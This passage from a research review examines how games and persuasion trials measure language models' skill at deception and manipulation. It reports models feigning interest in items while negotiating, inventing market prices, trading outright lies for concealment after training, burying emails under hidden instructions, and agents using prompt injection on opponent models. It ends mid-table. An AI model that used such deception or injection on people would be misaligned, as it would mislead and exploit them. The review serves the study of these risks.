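Of these studies, only *Hidden in Plain Text* compares lying by models and by people in the same game, and it tested a single model, GPT-4o, so forecasters have one uncertain data point and no trend. Peskov and colleagues' human baseline is more detailed, but it is hard to compare with the model studies, which used different games and definitions of a lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso left trials with people to future work.

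The transcripts from the human Mafia games could still serve as a baseline for comparing models over time. A researcher could have each new model play the same version of Mafia, then run the same detector on its games and the human ones. Whenever a better detector came out, the researcher would have to run it on all the old games, including the human ones, because otherwise an improvement in the detector would look like a decline in the models' ability to lie. But this would only measure how well models avoid detection by other models.

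Mini-Mafia would suit a test with human listeners, because a game needs only three speakers and two rounds of discussion. A person could play the villager and a fixed program the detective, while the mafioso could be either a person or one of a series of models. The villager would report their suspicions before and after each message, so the researcher could see which messages changed their mind. To detect a ten-point difference in win rate between human and model mafiosi, the researcher would need almost 400 games with each. The researcher would also need new villagers for each model, because people who had played against earlier models might have learned to spot later ones.

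## Poker and bargaining, where results are counted in chips or money

A successful lie in poker or bargaining wins chips, points or dollars, rather than a vote as in a hidden-role game, so researchers can measure how much a player gained as well as whether it won. Poker is the simpler case because players can bluff without speaking.

### Why poker programs bluff at a fixed rate

Suppose two players reach the last round of betting with 100 chips in the pot. The first holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and bets 100. The second has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. If the second player calls, they lose 100 chips against the unbeatable hand and win 200, the pot plus the bet, against a bluff.

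If the first player bluffs once for every two bets with a strong hand, the second player does equally well by calling or folding. In three calls they lose 100 chips twice and win 200 once, for a total of zero, the same as folding every time. With one bluff for every strong hand, the second player would gain 100 chips in every two calls and should always call. With one bluff for every four strong hands, they would lose 200 chips in every five calls and should always fold, and the strong hands would then win nothing beyond the pot. The balance for any size of bet is

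share of bets that are bluffs = bet / (pot + 2 × bet)

This gives a third for a bet the size of the pot and a quarter for a bet of half the pot.

The formula doesn't depend on the opponent. At the balanced rate, the first player wins an average of 100 chips per bet whether the opponent always folds or always calls. Two strategies are in equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. A program can therefore bluff better than any person without modeling how people think.

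### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em in January 2017. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands across 120,000 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put a strong professional's usual win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

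Libratus approximated an equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimisation, the method that DeepRole later used for Avalon. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts the computation at more than 15 million core-hours. Each night during the match, Libratus filled gaps in its own strategy that the professionals' bet sizes had exposed, but it didn't model the players' weaknesses.

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player hold'em. Playing against five of them at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. Its main strategy took about 12,400 core-hours to compute, less than a thousandth of the total for Libratus. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, but Pluribus still won after learning only from games against itself. Poker forbids alliances, which may be why self-play was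 enough in poker but not in Diplomacy.

### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models can explain the theory of bluffing but have been much worse at applying it. Provost and colleagues had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium, and adjusted the results for luck. Li, Wang and Huang later used the same opponent to test newer models. These are some of the results:

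| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136 |
| A program that checks if it can and otherwise folds | 65 |
| Grok 4 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | 6 |

GPT-4 lost chips about twice as fast as a program that never bet, so much of the progress since then may come from avoiding blunders. GPT-5.3 still misread about 2% of its hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit.

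GPT-5.3 also bluffed poorly. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, it raised again with only its best hands and called with nearly everything else. An observant opponent would soon learn to fold to the second raise, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it didn't exploit this habit. Provost and colleagues compare this to always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, which breaks even against a player who chooses at random but loses to anyone who notices. The loss of 16 big blinds therefore understates what an observant expert could win.

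In *PokerSkill*, Li and colleagues more than halved GPT-5.5's losses without changing the model. Their harness labels each situation by features such as the shared cards and the betting so far. It then shows the model only the advice experienced players wrote for that situation and rules out unreasonable actions.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a heads-up poker tournament in which each pair of ten models played 20,000 hands. The models played every series of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards, to reduce the effect of luck. Both players saw each other's cards after every hand and kept a record of the series, so they had a chance to learn an opponent's habits. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, o3 won 29.7 and Grok 4 won 27.1, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9.

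Gemini 3 Pro, which was in the top tier at both Werewolf and chess, lost 15.2 and came eighth. It folded 44% of the time when an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. A forecaster who knew only the Werewolf ranking would have expected it to bluff better. The result fits Kelly's description of the challenge of poker as quantifying uncertainty rather than building alliances.

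A player's winnings also depend on its opponents. Grok 4 came third in the tournament, yet it lost twice as much to GTO Wizard AI as Gemini 3 Pro did. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents and owed its total to large wins in those matches. The two tests also used different prompts and chip stacks, which may explain some of the reversal.

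*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Game Arena had poker ratings for 28 models by October 2026. GPT-6 Astra led with 439 points. GPT-5.2, which won the earlier tournament, was ninth with 363. Given that gap, Astra should beat GPT-5.2 in about 61% of 100-hand sessions.

Chip totals can also differ from direct assessments of skill. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips but ranked fifth by average score across nine skills, such as choosing the size of a bet. Four of the other models were too close to separate.

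### Deal or No Deal

In bargaining, players can use words to change what the other side will accept. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), an early experiment by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook, has two players divide a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each. The players chat until they agree, and both get nothing if they fail.

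Suppose the pool holds three books, two hats and a ball. To Ann, a book is worth 0, a hat 3 and the ball 4. To Bob, a book is worth 2, a hat 1 and the ball 2. If Ann takes the hats and Bob takes the rest, she gets 6 points and he gets 8. But Ann could pretend to want the books, then give them up in return for the ball. She would then get 10 points, 4 more than before, and Bob would get 6, 2 fewer.

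Lewis and colleagues found that their program feigned interest, although nobody had taught it to. They first trained a language model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had it negotiate with another copy, rewarded it for points, and let it simulate the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. They reported examples of the tactic but not how often it happened, so the experiment doesn't show how many points it earned.

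Against the imitation model, which was trained only to imitate people, the improved program averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2 and reached a deal 94% of the time. Against people, it averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2 and reached a deal only 57% of the time. The imitation model had averaged 4.7 points against people, so the extra training did not raise the score against them. The improved program had learned to hold out against an opponent that gave way, but people often preferred no deal to a bad one. A forecast based on its results against the imitation model would have greatly overestimated its score against people.

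### What a payoff measures

Payoffs contain information that a record of wins leaves out. In Ann and Bob's negotiation, the highest possible combined score is 16 points, so a researcher can calculate how close any deal comes to the best one. A point is also worth the same every year, unlike a point of Elo rating. People and models can bargain from the same starting position, and a researcher can compare their results in the same unit. Payoffs still depend on the opponent, so measuring a trend in them requires a fixed opponent, just as it does for wins.

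*When LLM Agents Negotiate* calculates a more elaborate benchmark, the equilibrium of its supply-chain negotiations. This equilibrium specifies when the firms should agree, what form the contract should take and how they should divide the gains, so the study can compare a model's deal with what a rational bargainer would have obtained.

Game Arena, by contrast, leaves the amounts out of its ratings. Its bargaining game is close to that of Lewis and colleagues, but Plomecka and colleagues score each negotiation only as a win, a draw or a loss. A player who wins 6 points to 5 therefore earns as much credit as one who wins 9 to 1. This scoring also turns a game in which both sides can gain into a contest, since a player who gets 7 points loses if the other gets 8.

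But even an exact payoff can reflect something other than influence, such as patience. Suppose a buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to divide $100, and delay makes the money worth less to each of them. The seller should accept any offer at least as good as what they could get by waiting. If both sides follow this reasoning, the buyer, who proposes first, gets

buyer's share = (1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

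Here b and s are the fractions of the money's value that the buyer and the seller keep after each round of delay. If both keep 90%, the buyer gets about $53. If the seller keeps only 80%, the buyer gets about $71. The extra $18 comes entirely from the seller's impatience, and the buyer doesn't have to say anything beyond the offer.

Arithmetic can raise a payoff too. A player who works out that Bob wants the books and Ann wants the hats can immediately propose a division that leaves both better off than splitting each kind of item evenly. A model that improves at this calculation will score more points without becoming more persuasive. This may be why silence barely changed buyers' average share in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*.

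In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder should accept any positive amount, but people often reject low offers as unfair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that models do the same unless told to maximise their payoff. How much a proposer can take from a model therefore depends partly on the model's prompt.

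### Stronger models against weaker ones and people

Stronger models tend to get better deals from weaker ones, but the advantage is modest. Plomecka and colleagues rated 39 models in 28,326 negotiations. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 317 points and GPT-5.4 mini came last with 0. All but three models were within 192 points of one another, and a gap of 192 points gives the higher-rated model an expected score of 75%.

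The newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, leads o3, a model from the previous year (April 2025), by 130 points at bargaining. That lead gives it an expected score of 68%, so it would still often get the worse half of a deal with o3. In chess, it leads o3 by 717 points, for an expected score of 98%. These figures don't prove that models have improved less at bargaining than at chess, because some sets of private values in bargaining favour one side, and this luck narrows the gaps between models.

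Overall strength is also an unreliable guide to how well an individual model bargains. Claude Opus 5 was eighth across Game Arena's ten games and 30th at bargaining, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning was 32nd overall and tenth at bargaining. Among the 28 models with ratings in all three games, bargaining rank has a correlation of about 0.5 with chess rank and about 0.4 with poker rank. The difference between the two correlations is too small to mean much, so chess, which has no conversation or hidden information, predicts bargaining about as well as poker, which involves bluffing.

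Anthropic tested the effect on real goods in Project Deal (2026). Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the items. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2 to $3 more per item when selling and paid $2 to $3 less when buying, a noticeable difference given that the average deal was worth about $22.

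The employees with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as the others did, so they had lost money without noticing. This matters for manipulation because people who don't notice a loss have no reason to complain or change agents. But the agents were bargaining with each other, and Opus may have done better by judging prices better rather than by manipulation. Employees' instructions to bargain hard or gently made no clear difference to prices.

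There is less evidence about bargaining between models and people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people traded chips in groups of three and received their gains as a cash bonus. Models then played from the same starting positions, but only with other models. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the human and model groups gained similar amounts in total. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people conceded less and had more offers refused. Models that make generous offers to each other might do badly against people who concede less, but the experiment didn't test this.

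In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025 and set its own prices. Employees talked it into discounts, and it gave some items away, which cost the shop money. The model had been trained to be helpful, but the job required it to refuse people, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Still, the project illustrates that skill at argument does little to help a seller who gives in whenever a customer asks.

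### The returns to deception

A few experiments have measured whether particular tactics improve results. In NegotiationArena, which Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, models play ultimatum games, trade resources and haggle over prices. *Information Bargaining* (2025) recounts that the models could raise their payoffs by feigning desperation. Bianchi and colleagues put the gain at about 20% against an ordinary GPT-4.

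This is better evidence of influence than a ranking because it compares the same model with and without the act. Pretending to be desperate also gives the other side no new reason to think the goods are worth more or less. But GPT-4 was trained to be accommodating, and a market trader who hears hard-luck stories every day might give up much less than 20%. The actor was also told to appear desperate, so the result concerns capability rather than propensity.

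Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT compared many more tactics in a competition they reported in 2025. Contestants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. These are correlations, and contestants who made their agents warm may also have given them better advice about what to offer.

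Some contestants used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will obey them. An agent might tell its opponent to reveal the lowest price it would accept. This can be very profitable against a model that obeys, but a person would find the message odd. Points won this way count in full towards an agent's payoff but provide no evidence about its ability to manipulate people.

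The competition also scored how satisfied the other side was with the negotiation, which a count of points or dollars leaves out. A seller who discovers after the sale that a buyer was only pretending to be desperate may refuse to deal with that buyer again. In a one-off game, the lie has no consequences after the deal closes, so tactics that succeed there could hurt a firm that needs the same suppliers next year. A swindler who never expects to meet the victim again faces incentives much closer to those of the game.

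## Whether skill carries over to other games and tasks

A model that has learned to manipulate, and not just to play one game well, should also do better at games it has never practised. Researchers can test this by training a model on some games and evaluating it on others. They can also give several models the same range of tasks and check whether the same models do best on each. If skill doesn't carry over even between games, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to conversations outside them.

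### Training on three hidden-role games

He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether skill carries over, in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They took six hidden-role games from SocialGym, a collection of 22 games, and trained small Qwen3 models on three: Werewolf, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, four players share a secret word, two others have a related one (such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner"), and all six must describe their word without naming it. In Insider, the group guesses a word by asking yes-or-no questions, then tries to identify the player who knew it all along.

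The other three games (Resistance, Spyfall and Chameleon) were for testing only. In Spyfall, the spy is the only player who doesn't know a secret location. In Chameleon, one player has to give a clue to a secret word without knowing the word.

The models first learned to imitate the winners in 292 games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model being trained took one seat, copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the other side. The model played each deal of the roles eight times, and the training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the games it won. Apart from a penalty for unreadable moves, the reward depended only on winning. Training ran for 180 rounds of 36 deals each, or almost 52,000 games.

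The main model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters. These are its win rates as a whole team against Gemma-3-27B, with 360 games behind each figure:

| Stage of training | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
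| After 240 rounds | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation added 23 points on the three trained games but only one on the held-out games, so little of what the model learned carried over. Reinforcement learning added 24 points on the trained games and 15 on the held-out ones.

The 15-point gain is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose to report the 180-round version based on its results on the held-out games. When they repeated the training, the second model won 38.1% of its held-out games after 180 rounds, about the same as the untrained model. Ten more runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%. All ten finished above the imitation stage, so some skill carries over, but a gain of about six points seems more typical. Reinforcement learning added four points on the held-out games for a smaller Qwen3 model and seven for a larger one, compared with 32 and 21 points on the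 trained games.

He and colleagues also rated the models against nine others in 17 competitive games. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's Elo rating by 42 points (95% interval 18 to 66), but the improvement came from hidden-role games. The smaller and larger models also improved at bargaining. None of the three improved significantly at the games of bluffing or social strategy.

Between rounds 180 and 240, the model kept getting better at the games it practised and got much worse at the others. As a spy in Resistance, it went from playing a fail card on 98% of missions to 60%, and from winning 52 of 60 games to 27. A caught Chameleon can still win by naming the secret word, and the model's success rate at this fell from 92% to 37%. In one game, it said as the Chameleon that it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed "moo", its own clue.

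A forecaster who followed only the trained games would have seen steady progress during those 60 rounds. The same could happen if developers trained their models on a public benchmark such as Werewolf.

### The side that has to deceive

The overall win rates combine the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, with the hidden side, which has to deceive. He and colleagues separated the two and added a second opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, that the model had never met in training. These win rates cover all six games:

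| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

On the majority side, the model improved by about the same amount against both opponents. On the hidden side, it learned to deceive Gemma-3-27B in particular. Reinforcement learning added 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure is based on 360 games, so chance could have hidden a gain of a few points against Qwen, but not one of 22.

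The transcripts suggest that the hidden players learned to copy their opponents. Partway through training, 45% of their speeches were near-copies of something an opponent had said, up from 2%. In one game, the Chameleon repeated one player's clue, "wool", and then a different player's accusation against an innocent citizen, whom the players voted out. People might well notice a player who repeats others so often.

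The majority side improved by sharing information and voting together. The share of the seer's speeches that reported an inspection rose from 35% to 63%, and the share of voting rounds in which all the villagers agreed rose from 35% to 64%. In one game, three villagers repeated the seer's speech almost word for word. One of them, Shirley, repeated the seer's remark that others were trying to target Shirley. All four then voted out a werewolf.

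Training against a single opponent may explain the failure on the hidden side. The Werewolf model that Ye and colleagues trained against a varied set of models won seven of its ten games as the werewolves against human veterans. Ten games is a very small sample, but the result suggests that deception learned against many opponents may be more general. Nobody seems to have trained one copy of a model against a single opponent and another copy against many, then compared how well the two play against people.

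*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* supports the result for the majority side. The researchers trained a model to play all the villagers in nine-player Werewolf, then tested it against nine different models playing the werewolves. Its win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B. The researchers did not run the same test for a model trained to play the werewolves.

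Researchers trained models directly to influence votes in One Night Werewolf, a short version of Werewolf in which the Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to turn the vote against someone else. When they rewarded the Minion for votes against a target of its own choosing, the share of votes against that target rose by 28.7 points for one model and by between 2 and 12 points for the other four. So models can learn to steer a vote when they are rewarded specifically for doing so. But the voters were language models that stayed the same throughout training, so a model could have succeeded by learning the habits of those particular voters.

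When winning was the only reward, the models clearly improved in just one of the four Avalon roles tested, the Assassin, an evil player who tries to identify Merlin at the end of the game. In this role they came to say less, often just agreeing with the others until it was time to guess. Their win rate rose because they got better at reading the other players, but a forecaster who saw only the win rate could easily have mistaken this for better deception.

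Trying to influence other players can even backfire, because a villager who persuades others to vote for the wrong person hurts the village. The researchers gave untrained models on the village side written instructions to plan their influence on the other players. With these instructions, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%, but it rose to 34% when the instructions also told the model to estimate everyone's role first.

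In the same study's blind ratings of complete games, the trained model scored 2.70 out of 5 for influence and coordination, and the untrained model scored 1.54. These ratings are weak evidence about influence on people, because the raters could see every role and were judging the play rather than being persuaded by it. The paper describes the raters as human, but one of its checks treats the model Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator.

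### From falsehood to concealment

He and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour outside the games. They used AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from the person it is talking to, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the person and judged the answers. These are the results for 290 conversations:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Concealing or evasive | False |
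|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning made outright falsehoods less common, but the model replaced them with concealment and evasion, and the share of truthful conversations did not change significantly. The same shift happened in the games. Between imitation and round 240, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. In a hidden-role game, other players can catch a false statement of fact by checking it against the record, but they can't easily refute a suspicion.

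Concealment can be manipulation too. Counting only false statements would suggest that the model's dishonesty had halved, from 62% to 31% of conversations, when three-quarters of the conversations were still less than truthful. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that training on games can change how a model behaves elsewhere. But it is a change in propensity, since the test did not record whether the other party believed the model. The other party was also a model, and no people took part in any of the games.

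### Training on bargaining

Bargaining skills carry over mainly between tasks that are very alike. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on six tasks and tested each copy on all six. Two tasks are about dividing goods: Deal or No Deal, and CaSiNo, in which two campers share out food, water and firewood. Two are about haggling over a price, one based on Craigslist advertisements and the other set in a simulated marketplace. In the remaining tasks, the model negotiates a job contract or the time of a meeting. The table shows how much each copy gained or lost compared with the untrained model, on a scale where 100 is the best possible result:

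| Trained on | Deal or No Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job contract | Meeting | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | +7 | +2 | −4 | 0 | +7 | −2 |
| CaSiNo | +1 | +3 | −1 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Craigslist | −2 | +2 | +27 | −3 | −4 | +32 |
| Job contract | +3 | +4 | +1 | +12 | +7 | −1 |
| Meeting | +2 | 0 | −15 | −17 | +24 | 0 |
| Marketplace | −3 | −1 | +18 | −11 | −3 | +66 |

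A copy gained an average of 23 points on the task it had practised. Practice at one kind of haggling also helped a great deal with the other. Excluding those two results, practice lowered scores on unpractised tasks by about one point on average. The copy that had learned to schedule meetings became much worse at negotiating prices and contracts.

A set of bargaining habits carried over between the two price tasks. The untrained model almost always opened at or above the price it hoped to pay, and it often told the seller what that price was. After training on Craigslist, it opened below its target in 78% of games and raised its offers slowly. In one game with an asking price of $275 and a target of $209, the untrained model offered $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, turned down $250 and settled at $190. Of the 32 points gained on the marketplace task, 27 had already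 appeared after imitation training, before reinforcement learning began.

Opening with an ambitious offer and not revealing one's budget are ordinary bargaining tactics. But through imitation, the Craigslist buyer also learned to cite market prices, which it did in 30% of its messages, up from 4%. The task supplied no market prices, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model made some up. They do not report whether it also invented prices in the marketplace task, so we can't tell whether this deceptive tactic carried over.

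Transfer can be greater when a model learns several tasks in turn. Hua and colleagues trained one copy of the model on all six tasks, starting with arranging meetings. It scored 62 on meetings after that stage and 76 after training on the two division games, with no further practice at meetings. The test set was small, but if the result holds up, testing tasks one pair at a time may underestimate what a model gains from broad training, which is closer to how developers train their largest models.

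### Comparing rankings across tasks

Training experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, but a forecaster usually has to compare different models, and needs to know whether a high rank at one kind of manipulation predicts a high rank at another. Zaman and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.055 between model rankings on five tasks, which suggests that it doesn't.

Their experiment was large. Six models went through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, and the researchers varied three things in each. The instructions ranged over five levels, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The reward for success had three levels, and so did the difficulty of succeeding honestly. The rankings use only the scenarios that permitted manipulation. They cover these five settings:

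| Setting | The model's role | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Divides 100 tokens with a copy of itself | Overstating its private value by more than 10% |
| Debate | Argues the false side before three model jurors | Moving the jurors' average belief by at least 10 points out of 100 |
| Village | Contributes tokens to a common pool | The share of its tokens that it keeps |
| Sales | Answers five questions about a product | Misleading or false answers |
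| Committee | Rates candidates while secretly tied to one | Favouring that candidate in its private ratings |

Only the debate score measures an effect on someone else's beliefs. The committee score comes from ratings the model submits before it discusses anything with the other members. In the other three settings, the score records what the model chose to do, whether or not it fooled anyone. The rankings therefore mostly compare how the models tend to behave.

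The sixth setting, which is not included in the 0.055 figure, shows how much willingness matters. The models sorted an email inbox under hidden instructions to bury messages on a certain topic. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried them, even with explicit permission, while Llama 3.3 70B had a suppression rate of 72% with permission. Claude is much more capable than Llama, so its low rate reflects unwillingness rather than inability.

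The debate ranking, the only one that measures persuasion, correlated negatively with the village ranking (−0.60) and the sales ranking (−0.54). The model that persuaded the jurors most also gave the fewest misleading answers as a seller. This could mean that skill at persuasion and willingness to mislead are separate, but it could equally be chance. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the ten in this study ranged from −0.60 to 0.55.

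*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how small samples can mislead. Across seven models, two tests of AI agents' safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

The average of ten correlations is more reliable than any one of them, but it is still imprecise. By a rough calculation, an average as low as 0.055 would turn up about one time in 20 if the true correlation between any two tasks were 0.5, and about one time in six if it were 0.3. So the experiment is good evidence against a strong general tendency to manipulate, but a weak one could exist. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two tasks would require about 30 models.

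To forecast capability, the experiment would also need different scoring. It would instruct every model to manipulate as well as it could, and score the change in the target's beliefs or decisions, as in the debate. It would need to count refusals separately, so that an unwilling model did not look like an incapable one.

### General capability as an explanation

Scores that measure how well models perform, instead of how often they manipulate, tend to agree much more. One example is the correlation of 0.65 between the Diplomacy scores of Duffy and colleagues and Chatbot Arena ratings. The paper mentions 13 models in one place and 16 in another, but its table of the two scores lists 12, and those 12 do give that figure. The standard method for a correlation's margin of error puts the 95% interval at

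tanh(0.775 ± 1.96 / √(12 − 3)) ≈ 0.12 to 0.89

where 0.775 is the value whose hyperbolic tangent is 0.65. The true relationship could thus be very strong or barely there. A single model makes a visible difference, since the correlation falls to 0.56 without o3. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest Chatbot Arena rating of the 12 but came sixth at Diplomacy.

Even a precise correlation of 0.65 would not show that either test measures influence. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model play Diplomacy, and none of them ever persuades anyone. The small one gets 14% of its orders wrong, the medium one 10% and the large one 6%, and these error rates determine their scores. Users of a website compare the three models' answers to programming questions and prefer the large model's, because its code works most often. The two tests would still rank the models in the same order.

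Even an imperfect link to general capability can have this effect. If two scores each correlate at 0.8 with general capability, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. This is almost exactly the correlation between Diplomacy and Chatbot Arena scores.

A model's scores on different benchmarks partly reflect a shared factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 open models from 21 families and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in their benchmark scores. The main factor was close to an average of all the benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check how far a safety test merely reflects this factor. The method calculates a general capability score for each model from ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of logic and common sense, and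 correlates it with the safety test results.

A forecaster could do the same for a game. With general capability scores for each model, it is also possible to estimate the correlation that would remain between a game and a persuasion trial if all the models were equally capable:

remaining correlation = (r − g × p) / √((1 − g²) × (1 − p²))

Here r is the correlation between the game and the persuasion trial, and g and p are the correlations of the game and the trial with general capability. Suppose r is 0.65. If g and p are both 0.8, the correlation that remains after controlling for general capability is about 0.03, and the game adds almost nothing to what a general benchmark predicts. If g and p are both 0.5, the remaining correlation is about 0.53, and the game measures something that matters for persuasion but general benchmarks miss.

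Training experiments partly avoid this problem because they test the same model before and after. But training can also improve basic competence. In the experiment by He and colleagues, imitation alone cut the share of incoherent speeches from 17% to 5%, and a model that speaks coherently will win more games without being any more manipulative.

General capability doesn't fully explain how well models do at these games. In SocialGym, no model was best at every game, and the rankings changed with the type of game and the role. A forecaster would therefore want scores for the deceiving role in several different games, and would need to check that those scores still predict persuasion after controlling for general capability.

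### Stable skill in people

Some people consistently negotiate better than others. In *Are Some Negotiators Better than Others?*, Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues (2008) had people bargain with several partners. Stable differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in how much they gained. Each person repeated the same kind of exercise, so the result shows that skill carries over to new partners, but not whether it carries over to new tasks.

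Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, calls the results of research on which traits make a good negotiator relatively weak, and argues that the outcome depends on how both parties' characteristics interact. Intelligence seems to help less than one might expect. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, highly intelligent negotiators in one of Elfenbein's studies created more value for the two sides to share but claimed slightly less of it for themselves, so they did not come out significantly ahead.

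There is also some evidence of a general skill at deception. In *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012), people took turns telling truths and lies while the others judged them. Those who were better at spotting lies were also harder to read when they spoke, and neither skill was related to intelligence. In Clocktower Radio's league, models that win more often as good also tend to win more often as evil, but the models differ far more in general capability than the volunteers in a psychology experiment do. Until someone controls for that difference, the pattern is not evidence that models share the human skill.

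## Persuasion and manipulation tested on people outside games

Forecasters want game results to predict how far a model can change what people believe or do. Researchers have also measured this directly, in trials with tens of thousands of participants. In a standard trial, each participant first rates a statement about, say, nuclear power from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group, which might chat about an unrelated subject. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

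effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuaded group ends at 57 while the control group ends at 47. The effect is 10 percentage points, because ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50, so the effect doesn't show that one person in ten changed sides. When the outcome is a yes-or-no action, such as signing a petition, an effect of 10 points means that ten more people in every hundred took the action.

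### Models against human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received personal data about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement only from 1 to 5, so the results are in odds instead of points. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81%, compared with a human opponent who had no data (95% interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of

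1.81 / (1 + 1.81) ≈ 64%

With the data, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without it, GPT-4's lead was 22% and could be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it.

Each participant had to argue an assigned side, and all groups except the one that debated GPT-4 with access to participants' personal data tended to become more convinced of that side. Every group debated, so the trial can't separate the opponent's influence from the effect of arguing the assigned side.

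In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the option they were promoting. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader had to promote the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that the advice might be unhelpful. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

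| Advice | Correct answers |
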